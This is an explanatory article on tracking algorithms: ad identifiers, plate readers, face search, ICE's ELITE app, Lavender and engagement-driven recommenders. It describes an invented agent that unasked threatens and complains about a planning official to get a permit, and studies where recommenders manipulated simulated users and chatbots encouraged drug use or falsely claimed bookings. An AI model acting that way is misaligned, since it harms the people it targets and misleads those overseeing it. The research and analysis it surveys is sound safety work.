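# Algorithms that track and pursue people, and whether advanced ones could become a threat

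## What it means for an algorithm to pursue a person

Algorithms that track people are computer programs that recognise a person from data, record where that person goes, or estimate what they will do next. Advertising companies use them to choose which advertisement reaches which phone, police forces use them to match faces and log car number plates, and social media companies use them to choose what each user sees. A more recent and more general addition is AI agents, which can work through instructions given in ordinary language using a web browser, an email account or a command line. People who study these systems disagree about whether more capable versions could become a threat, and how they would cause harm. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from using "algorithm" and "AI" for machines that have little in common.

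### Algorithms, models and agents

An algorithm is a series of definite steps that turns an input into an output. A programmer can write every step by hand for a program that sorts names alphabetically. Nobody knows how to write the steps for tasks such as recognising faces, so engineers have a computer work them out from examples. The result is a trained model, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts over many examples until the outputs score well.

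A system's objective is the measure that training makes it score well on. For an advertising model, it might be the share of advertisements that people click. An objective is always a countable substitute for what the makers want, and a system can score well on it without doing what they want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of an OpenAI model from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the model was very good at producing what an automated grader would mark highly, which was often not what the user had meant. That is one commentator's impression of one model, but the same problem can arise in any system with an objective.

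A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. On its own it only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add what METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search, and the scaffold runs it and feeds the results back as text. The model then writes the next action, and the loop continues until the task is finished or a limit on time or text is reached.

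An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts to what happens, while a tool returns an output and leaves the aim and the next step to a person. The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest, and there are rival formal tests for where it falls. Systems also differ in breadth. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as ranking posts, while a general agent works across many.

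### Five jobs, and a woman who has moved

To pursue a person, an algorithm has to do five things. It has to identify her, by establishing that a particular face, account or device is hers. It has to locate her, either on a map or at an address where a message will reach her. It also has to predict what she will do, act on her in some way, and adapt when she responds. A system that only identifies and locates her is doing surveillance. The word "pursuit" fits once the system adapts, because it then uses her attempts to get away as information for following her.

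In an invented case, Mara has left a man who frightened her. She has moved to another town and changed her phone number but kept the same phone and car.

An advertising system recognises the phone. Many phones carry an advertising identifier, a string of characters that stays the same when the phone number changes. If her settings allow, apps share the identifier along with a rough location, and within days she sees advertisements for furniture shops in the new town. The system has identified a device (it may not have her name), located it roughly, predicted what its owner might buy and acted by showing her advertisements. When she ignores the sofas, it adapts by trying curtains. It does all five jobs, but very weakly, and the most it does to her directly is change the advertisements she sees.

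The plate-reader network does less, but it may matter more to her. A roadside camera photographs her car, software reads the plate, and a database stores it with the time and place. The record identifies the car, and its owner through the registration, and locates the car to within a few metres. The network as described makes no forecast and takes no action, but a person with access to a month of its records could work out when she leaves for work.

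A man whose partner has left him gives a general agent her name, some old photographs and the instruction to find out where she lives. The agent searches for her name and compares the photographs with pictures on public pages, but doesn't find her. An old profile describes her as a town planner and keen climber, so the agent predicts that she has taken a similar job and joined a climbing club, and it searches the web pages of planning departments and climbing clubs. This produces two candidates, so it poses as a recruiter and writes to one of her former colleagues to find out which is her. The agent has now done all five jobs, though the man would have to go to her door himself.

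Meanwhile, a property company has told a different agent to get a warehouse permit approved by the end of the month. Mara, in her new job, has put the application on hold because a drainage survey is missing. The agent's plan lists the hold as the obstacle. It finds her name on the paperwork, looks her up, and finds traces of the town she left and why she left. Its next message to her mentions that people there might like to know where she is. When she doesn't reply, it sends her supervisor a complaint about her work. The agent has identified Mara, located her, predicted her behavior, acted and adapted, though nobody at the company asked it to.

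### Four questions to ask of any threat

A threat model is an account of how harm would come about. It specifies whose aim the harm serves, what the system can do, what it has access to, and what could stop it.

| | Whose aim? | What ability? | What access? | What could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising system | The advertiser's and the advertising company's | Guessing how she will respond to an advertisement | Her device identifier and browsing records | Resetting the identifier, blocking software, privacy law |
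| Plate-reader network | That of whoever runs or searches it | Reading plates and matching them to a list | Roadside cameras, registration records | Limits on who may search and on how long records last |
| Agent told to find her | The man's | Open-ended search, writing believable messages | The public web, data for sale, an email account | A model that refuses, a closed account, scarce data, the police |
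| Agent seeking the permit | Nobody's, so far as Mara is concerned | Planning, research, putting pressure on people | Company email and files | Narrower access, human approval of messages, monitoring, shutdown |

The two agents could be the same software taking much the same steps. They differ in whose aim the harm serves, so the remedies differ too. The man commits misuse. He intends the harm and uses a system to cause it, so the law can deter or punish him. In the permit case, no person intends the harm. If someone at the company reads the log and shuts the agent down after its first message, they have caught a fault. If they cannot correct it in time, it is a loss of control, meaning harm from a system acting against the wishes of those responsible for it.

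It is also easy to confuse an agent's ability with its access to data. A mediocre agent with a login to the plate-reader database is more dangerous to Mara than a brilliant one with only a search engine. The man's agent can also combine with narrow systems that were never built to look for her. If it can buy advertising data or plate records, it can use them to identify and locate her.

### How far general agents had come by late 2026

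The advertising and plate-reader cases rely on abilities that have been common for years. The two agent cases depend on how long a sequence of steps a general agent can complete without going wrong. The best-known measure of this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a Berkeley nonprofit of about 30 people, funded mainly by private philanthropy, that receives free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies.

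*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It runs the agent six times on every task. Then it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

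P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also does not have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

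The figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at at least 16 hours. METR cautioned at the same time that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

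A test can only place a model between tasks it manages and tasks it fails, and the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for many of those are guesses rather than measurements. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. "At least 16 hours" is therefore best read as near or beyond the limit of what the suite can measure. A 50% success rate is also a low bar, as Marcus objected at the time in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. At 80% success, the figure for Mythos Preview is about 4 hours, according to the version of METR's chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

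On 20 November 2026, METR published a follow-up, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the 2025 paper's seven-month doubling time. But most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates, so one of Cotra's reasons for doubt still applies.

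The estimated pace of growth looks fairly solid despite uncertainty in the human times, but a specific horizon such as "a working week" does not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include that uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also affect the doubling time.

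AI models do worse at work whose success a program cannot check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap comes from how tasks are timed, since METR times newcomers to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor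 of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times.

METR's time horizon is an imperfect guide to the danger to Mara. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. None involved other agents, whether as partners or rivals, and very few penalized mistakes. The tasks therefore did not test how an agent would respond if Mara noticed the recruiter's message, warned her colleagues and deleted her profile. In another respect, the horizon may understate the danger. METR does not count searching ten million words for a few specific items as a long task, because the search can be split into short pieces and run in parallel. Checking every planning department and climbing club in the country is a similar search, so an agent with a short horizon could do much of it, given enough copies.

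### Where people disagree

There are four views of the danger. One is that it comes from people like the man looking for Mara, who use the software as their instrument. Another is that it comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, because they already steer people and learn from every response. A third is that general agents could turn against people without being told to, as in the permit case, because a person can stand in the way of almost any goal. The fourth is that advanced algorithms will remain a technology like any other, with risks that law, engineering and competent management can handle.

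These views part on five questions:

1. Does the danger depend on the system being an agent, or can a system with no goal of its own do as much harm?
2. Can a machine find someone who does not want to be found and takes care over the records she leaves?
3. Can a machine catch or outwit someone who knows about the pursuit and resists it?
4. Do AI systems go after people without being told to, in real use as well as in invented cases like the permit?
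5. Which safeguards work against which threat, when a measure that stops the man may do nothing about the permit agent?

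## The view that the danger is people using tracking tools

Civil-liberties groups worry about people like the man looking for Mara, though they worry less about former partners than about police forces and governments. In their view, a tracking tool doesn't need intentions of its own to be dangerous, because its user has them. A face-search program, like a telephone directory, has no intention of finding Mara. It becomes dangerous when someone with access to it and a motive uses it to look for her.

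The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, makes this argument mainly about government records. It accepts that agencies have to collect information to provide services and raise taxes, but says "the danger comes when the government begins pooling that data" and using it for unrelated purposes. Quintin (2026), an EFF staff member, goes further in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, arguing that as long as the surveillance industry exists, it will be "an irresistible tool for anti-democratic forces." Keeping government files separate would partly address the concern about pooling, but not Quintin's concern about the industry.

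The usual reply is that people who have done nothing wrong should welcome anything that makes them safer. In WBUR's radio programme *Inside the AI surveillance state*, the host put this to Beryl Lipton, an investigator at EFF. Lipton doubted that surveillance always makes people safer. She also said that anyone would object to a stranger who followed them around a grocery store and kept notes on them, and that digital systems now do much the same. These systems may keep their notes indefinitely, and somebody could decide to search them long afterwards.

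The person using a tracking tool need not be an official. The programme also featured Benn Jordan, a researcher who found at least 60 cameras made by Flock Safety open to the internet with no password. The cameras pick out people and follow their movements. In what Jordan called "Netflix for stalkers," anyone who found the right page could watch live or download a month of recordings.

### How a face search works

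Face search software finds the face in a photograph, then rotates and scales the image so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A trained model converts the face into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. No single number represents a simple feature such as nose length. During training, engineers show the model many photographs of the same people and adjust it until two pictures of one person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

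The program compares the new vector with a gallery, a store of vectors made earlier from photographs with names attached, such as visa or passport pictures. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The program lists every face in the gallery that scores above a threshold set by the operator, who therefore decides how similar a person must look to be listed.

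A small error rate produces many errors when a program searches a large gallery of faces. Suppose a program makes one false match per million comparisons, and an officer uses it to search 10 million faces for a woman in a photograph. The expected number of false matches is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 10. If the woman is in the gallery and the program finds her, the officer gets about 11 names, one of them right. If she isn't in the gallery, the officer gets a similar list of about 10 names, all wrong. An airport gate that compares a traveller with her own passport picture makes one comparison, so at the same setting its chance of a false match is one in a million. Good results at the gate are therefore little evidence of how well the program will search a large gallery. The error rate is also an average, and false matches are more likely between people who look alike, such as siblings.

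Watching a crowd raises a related problem. Imagine that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system catches 90% of listed people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (99,990 × 0.001), so an officer who acts on an alarm has roughly an 8% chance of stopping the right person. Most of the alarms are false because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list. The software is no worse than in the last example. If the watchlist holds 1,000 faces, the program makes 1,000 comparisons for each passer-by, so one false match per million comparisons gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

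Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the threshold as "deliberately high-matching" for Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to scan faces in the street. DHS gave no number in the Associated Press story that The Independent published as *ICE ramping up surveillance with face scans and data tracking*. The story also cites a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If the gallery held 10 million faces, even one false match per billion comparisons would produce about 1,000 false matches over 100,000 searches.

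The same story shows what can happen when the app finds no match. In January 2026 agents boxed in Luis Martinez's SUV as he drove to work in a Minneapolis suburb. One held a phone inches from his face and scanned it, asking repeatedly whether he was a US citizen. The scan found no match, and the agents let him go only when he produced his US passport, which he had been carrying for fear of such a stop. The lack of a match is very weak evidence about a person, who may not be in the gallery or may have photographed badly. A high threshold protects people from false matches but makes it more common to find no match, and it can't help someone whom agents hold anyway. Lawyers described such clients in NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web*, which draws on dozens of accounts from interviews and court documents.

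### Plates, phones and joined records

Reading a number plate is easier than recognising a face, because each plate is unique and designed to be read. A month of readings can reveal a driver's routine, as in Mara's case. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, spent $5 million in May 2025 on a Thomson Reuters subscription that includes plate-reader data, according to NPR.

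A plate also leads to a name through the vehicle register. NPR spoke to Emily, who was following an ICE vehicle around her Minneapolis neighbourhood in January 2026 when someone leaned out and photographed her and her car. As she left, the vehicle turned and cut her off. An agent called her by name, shouted "we're going to take you home!" and read her address aloud from a phone. Emily didn't know how the agents had found it, but another observer's experience suggests a plate lookup. Officers addressed Elle, who also lives in Minneapolis, by her wife's name, and the car she was driving is registered to her wife. A face search would have been unlikely to confuse the two women, whereas a plate lookup would return the registered owner's name whoever was driving.

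Phones are a third source, because companies called data brokers buy and resell the locations that apps share along with a phone's advertising identifier. The buyer gets identifiers, times and coordinates but no names. Still, a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday points fairly clearly to its owner. NPR reports that more than 70 Democratic members of Congress have asked the DHS inspector general to investigate the agency's use of phone-location tools without a warrant.

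Record-linking software matches separate files by details they share, such as a name and date of birth, an address or a plate number. Once it links a health record, a visa photograph and a car to the same person, an officer can use any one of them to find the other two. Mistakes carry over too. If a clinic has an old address for someone, agents may turn up at the door of whoever lives there now.

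ICE has many sources of data that it could combine. Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) describes a list, obtained by the news site 404 Media, of tools available to the agency's staff. The list includes a nationwide database of license plate readings, location data from smartphones, insurance claims, and tools for approaching people online undercover. It also includes Clearview AI, which searches for faces among billions of pictures from the internet, though staff get access only "under specific circumstances," according to the list. The document apparently dates from 2024, so it leaves out the newest tools, and some of those listed may no longer be available.

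### ELITE and the arrests in Woodburn

The most important of the newer tools is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). Palantir, a US company that builds data software for governments, made it for ICE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, drew on internal material and an officer's sworn testimony and revealed how ICE uses the app. It shows possible deportation targets as pins on a map. Each pin opens a dossier with the person's photograph, date of birth and immigration number, and a score out of 100 for how likely the address is to be current. According to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*, which summarises the user guide 404 Media obtained, an officer can filter people by criminal record and other criteria, or draw a shape on the map and select everyone inside it.

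The user guide and the officer's testimony both support reading the score as a guess about where someone lives. But in WKNO FM's *How ICE is using surveillance technology in immigration crackdowns* (2026), the WIRED reporter Caroline Haskins described it as the probability that a person will be in an area at a particular moment. That would make it a forecast of people's movements, which would be much more alarming.

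Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Reports disagree on how many patients this affects. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) describes an agreement covering nearly 80 million people, while NPR describes one limited to immigrants without legal status. The narrower agreement may be hard to carry out. KFF, a health research nonprofit that Bove quotes, doubts that the data can be used to separate those immigrants from other patients.

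The officer testified that his team would go to "a more dense population" rather than to a single pin with, say, a 10% chance of being right. In an invented example, a team could visit either a lone pin with a score of 90 or a street with 20 pins that each score 40. On average, it would find 0.9 targets at the lone pin and 8 on the street. A team that wants as many arrests as possible will choose the street, even though 12 of its 20 addresses are probably wrong. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* also criticises the system for favouring whole neighbourhoods over certainty about any one address. The calculation assumes that a score of 40 means a 40% chance, but according to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), the public record contains no information about ELITE's accuracy.

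The example resembles testimony a federal court heard about Woodburn, an Oregon town where many farm workers live. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the testimony. The app mapped people with an "immigration nexus," which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities and so included people who had since become citizens. According to the testimony, its leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate." On 30 October 2025, a team watched an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich." Officers relayed plate numbers at random to a colleague, who checked them against a database. A man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and the team followed it without confirming that he was the owner.

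An officer photographed a woman, known in court as M-J-M-A-, and searched for her face using the app Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person," but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not." A second search returned someone else. ICE arrested the woman anyway, sent her to a detention centre in Washington state, and later released her, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

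In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the agent has good reason to think that the particular person would escape before the agent could get a warrant. The order, which is preliminary and under appeal by the government, restricts how agents make arrests but doesn't ban the app. Haskins says that, as far as anyone knows, almost all of these tools are legal to use. This is compatible with the order, since an agent can use legal software to make an illegal arrest. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues are less sure that ELITE is legal, because they can find no public record of the interagency agreement that US law may require for matching personal data in this way.

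### What the authorities say

DHS told the Associated Press that its technology "aids in the arrest of criminal gang members, child sex offenders, murderers, drug dealers," and others, and that it respects civil liberties. The claim about arrests is very probably true, because a system that can find a farm worker can also find a murderer, and ELITE's filters let an officer search only for people with criminal records. But the statement doesn't include the share of people arrested with these tools who were serious offenders, which is needed to test it. The Oregon testimony suggests the share was low in that operation, though one operation can't establish what ICE does nationally.

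DHS also says that ELITE plays a minor part. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, its entry in the department's published list of AI systems, says that language models extract addresses from documents such as warrants, that officers review the results, and that the output is not "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people. DHS therefore exempts the system from the stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. The entry would conflict much less with 404 Media's account if it covers only the language model and the user guide covers the whole app. The claim about decisions is harder to reconcile with the testimony, because an app that helps determine which street a team visits significantly affects the people who live there, even if an officer reviews every address.

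The same entry relies heavily on the officers who do the reviewing. For *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) spoke to five ICE officials, who said ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. A recent recruit told him that new officers could use it before their background checks were complete. Loftus also reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app. This is a direct risk for someone in Mara's position, because if the man she left joined ICE during its hiring surge, he might be able to look for her from his work phone.

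The third defence concerns people who watch or protest against ICE. In January 2026 Colleen Fagan was filming agents in Portland, Maine, when they appeared to record her face and number plate. When she asked why, a masked agent replied on video, "We have a nice little database, and now you're considered a domestic terrorist." Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, later told a congressional hearing that there is no database of protesters.

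The video is weak evidence against Lyons, since the agent may only have wanted to frighten her. Emily's encounter doesn't contradict him either, because ordinary vehicle records would have been enough to find her name and address. But even if there is no special database of protesters, an observer's details can go into general files that other agencies search. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's data on its subjects can reach the systems that screen travellers at the border. An observer might then have trouble at an airport. How often this happens is unknown. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told NPR that it is still unclear how widely face recognition is used against protesters. He considers the uncertainty itself harmful, because people can't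 tell whether an agent is scanning them or bluffing.

### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The most serious allegations of this kind concern the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war. According to them, a system called Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they might spend 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

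A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the marked men and alerted officers when one entered his family home. The army reportedly waited until a man was at home with his relatives before bombing him there. Whether locating someone is harmless or lethal depends on what the recipient of the alert does next.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not opened its records. The two accounts may also partly concern different things, since the officers described what people did under pressure and the army described its rules. DHS and the Oregon witnesses disagree about ELITE in much the same way.

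### Who chooses the target, and who adapts

These tools identify and locate people, and some make limited predictions, but none of them decides who is worth pursuing. In Oregon, people made that decision. An ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Report ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas*, White House adviser Stephen Miller spoke publicly of 3,000 a day nationally, although government lawyers later told a court that no such quota existed. If the team had been ordered to find ten named fugitives instead, it would have used the same map and scores to search elsewhere.

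Scoring systems complicate this view. In the reported Lavender process, a man's name could appear without anyone involved having heard of him before. US Border Patrol reportedly does something similar within the country. Its units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation that Cushing relays in *border patrol*. In both cases, people choose a type of person to look for and a cut-off score, and the software supplies the names. Describing the software as a machine with its own aims would be misleading, but an official who approves a name after 20 seconds also has little part in choosing it.

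None of the systems changes its methods when the target responds. A Flock camera can follow someone across a car park, and a drone can do it from the air, but neither can switch to another method, such as questioning neighbours, once the person goes indoors. If Mara sells her car, the plate network loses her until somebody looks up her new plate. After the agents read out Emily's address, she drove to a restaurant and stayed there for hours in case they followed her home, and the database that held her address could not adjust to that. Officers can try again, as they did with Elle when they stopped outside her house, then came back later the same day and banged on the front door.

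## The view that recommender systems already pursue their users

The plate-reader network can no longer track Mara once she sells her car, but a social media feed adjusts every time she scrolls past a post. The recommender system behind the feed identifies her by her account, predicts how she will respond to each post, chooses which posts to show her, and uses her responses to choose the next ones. It hardly needs to locate her, because she opens the app herself. On this view, an algorithm already pursues everyone who has a feed, and the worry is more that it will change people than that it will find them.

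Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a well-known version of the argument, which *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) restates. Companies reward their recommenders for engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. If the reward covers a long enough period, a system may learn to choose posts for their effect on the user, not only for how well they match her current interests.

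A recommender system can benefit from changing a user's tastes because, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022, co-written by Russell) points out, some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content to match them, or people with strong tastes may respond more than people with mild ones. Nobody at the company has to intend the change, because training keeps whatever raises the system's score, whether that is predicting a user's tastes better or making her more responsive.

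A recommender system can also gain by changing which people use it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This may register as an improvement in the recommender's performance, because the people who stay respond more reliably.

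### From candidate posts to the next feed

When Mara opens the app, the system first narrows an enormous number of posts to a manageable list of candidates. It takes recent posts from accounts she follows and adds others that people with similar habits have liked. A trained model then estimates how likely she is to respond to each candidate in various ways, such as liking, replying to or sharing it.

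The next step turns those probabilities into one number. The company gives each type of response a weight, and the system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply, whether friendly or angry, has a weight of 10. Post A is a photograph of the harbour, with a 10% chance of a like from Mara and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a complaint about people who move to the town from elsewhere, with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Post A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20, and post B scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.35, so Mara sees the complaint first, although she is half as likely to like it.

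People choose the weights, and that choice alone can determine the order. If the company had given replies a weight of 2, post A would have scored 0.12 and post B 0.11, and Mara would have seen the harbour first. Post B ranks first only when the weight is above 2.5.

The system logs what it showed her and what she did, and engineers use the logs of all users to retrain the model. The log doesn't record how she would have responded to posts she never saw. If she replies to the complaint, the retrained model will predict that she is more likely to reply to similar posts and rank those posts higher, which gives her more chances to reply. Her feed can therefore gradually change a lot without anything in the system planning it.

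### One click or many

What the system can gain by changing Mara depends on how far ahead its objective counts. Some engineers train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring the most reward. The total it tries to maximise is usually

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the next post, r₂ the reward from the one after that, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next click matters. If it is close to 1, a click next month counts for nearly as much as a click now.

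Imagine that Mara always clicks on 20% of the gardening posts she sees. At first she clicks on only 10% of posts about local politics, but each one she sees raises that figure by 5 percentage points. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always show her gardening, and will average 2 clicks over ten posts. A system that maximizes total clicks over the ten posts will do better by showing her only politics, which averages 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + … + 0.55 = 3.25 clicks. It does worse than gardening on the first two posts, equally well on the third and better on the rest. By the end, Mara clicks on more than half of the political posts she sees.

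A next-click system can change her too, for instance if seeing many gardening posts makes her keener on gardening. But its training doesn't reward later clicks that result from that change, so it isn't trained to favor posts that change her. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described long-run training as a growing trend, citing work by YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. But research by a company's engineers doesn't establish how much of its live feed uses the method, so it is hard to know how many users this part of the argument applies to.

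### What recommenders learn to do to simulated users

The main studies of this incentive use simulated users. One reason is ethical, since a proper test would involve trying to manipulate real people. Another is that nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, while the programmer of a simulated user knows exactly what it prefers and how its preferences change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether long-run training would produce a manipulative strategy when one was available. Their recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made partisans more attached to their own, a rule loosely based on research into real social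 media users.

The trained recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three stages on users who were not part of its training. Centrists did not polarise in the simulation, and the recommender showed them the kind of articles they already liked.

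Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their definition usefully separates manipulation from mere influence. A recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect people's later preferences. Showing right-wing articles to left-wing users fits the definition, because it would be pointless in such a world.

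The tampering strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude alternative, which chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then mostly stuck with whichever source had done best. The system still learned to tamper each time the researchers repeated the training. This makes it harder to argue that companies would avoid manipulative systems simply because honest ones perform about as well.

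Carroll and colleagues measured how much such a strategy harms users. They compared recommenders trained on users' next response with others trained on responses over the long run, and scored each recommender's choices by both the preferences users ended up with and those they started with. Long-run training scored 7.49 by users' final preferences, compared with 5.71 for next-response training, but only −0.08 by their original preferences, compared with 1.99. The long-run system made users highly engaged, but with content that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The next-response system also changed users' preferences, though less.

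People's tastes also change for good reasons, so a drop in the second score doesn't prove harm. Carroll and colleagues therefore added a comparison with how preferences would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. When they penalised the long-run system for departing from both baselines, its score by original preferences rose to 6.21 and its engagement fell to 5.28. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which might matter to a company that sells advertising.

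Krueger and colleagues found that training only on the next click can fail to avoid the problem when a second process selects among the trained systems. In one of their tests, a program played a repeated game in which cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. Programs that learned only from the current round's points almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then trained many of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, even though each one's learning rule had not changed.

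One learning method also settled into cooperating in three of five runs without any such outer selection process, even though it counted only the current reward. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It then counted the points from that earlier cooperation as a reward for the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where reading about a topic increased a user's interest in it and people who disliked the top article visited less often. Adding the selection process made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The researchers tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple games but not on the news site.

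A company can create a similar outer process without reinforcement learning. If it runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one that people use most, it selects for long-run results, even if each version learns only from the next click.

Short-term feedback can also be enough when users have weaknesses to exploit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by another language model, in conversations of only one or two exchanges. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and a small minority approved if it encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it had read about them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else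 normal advice. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed.

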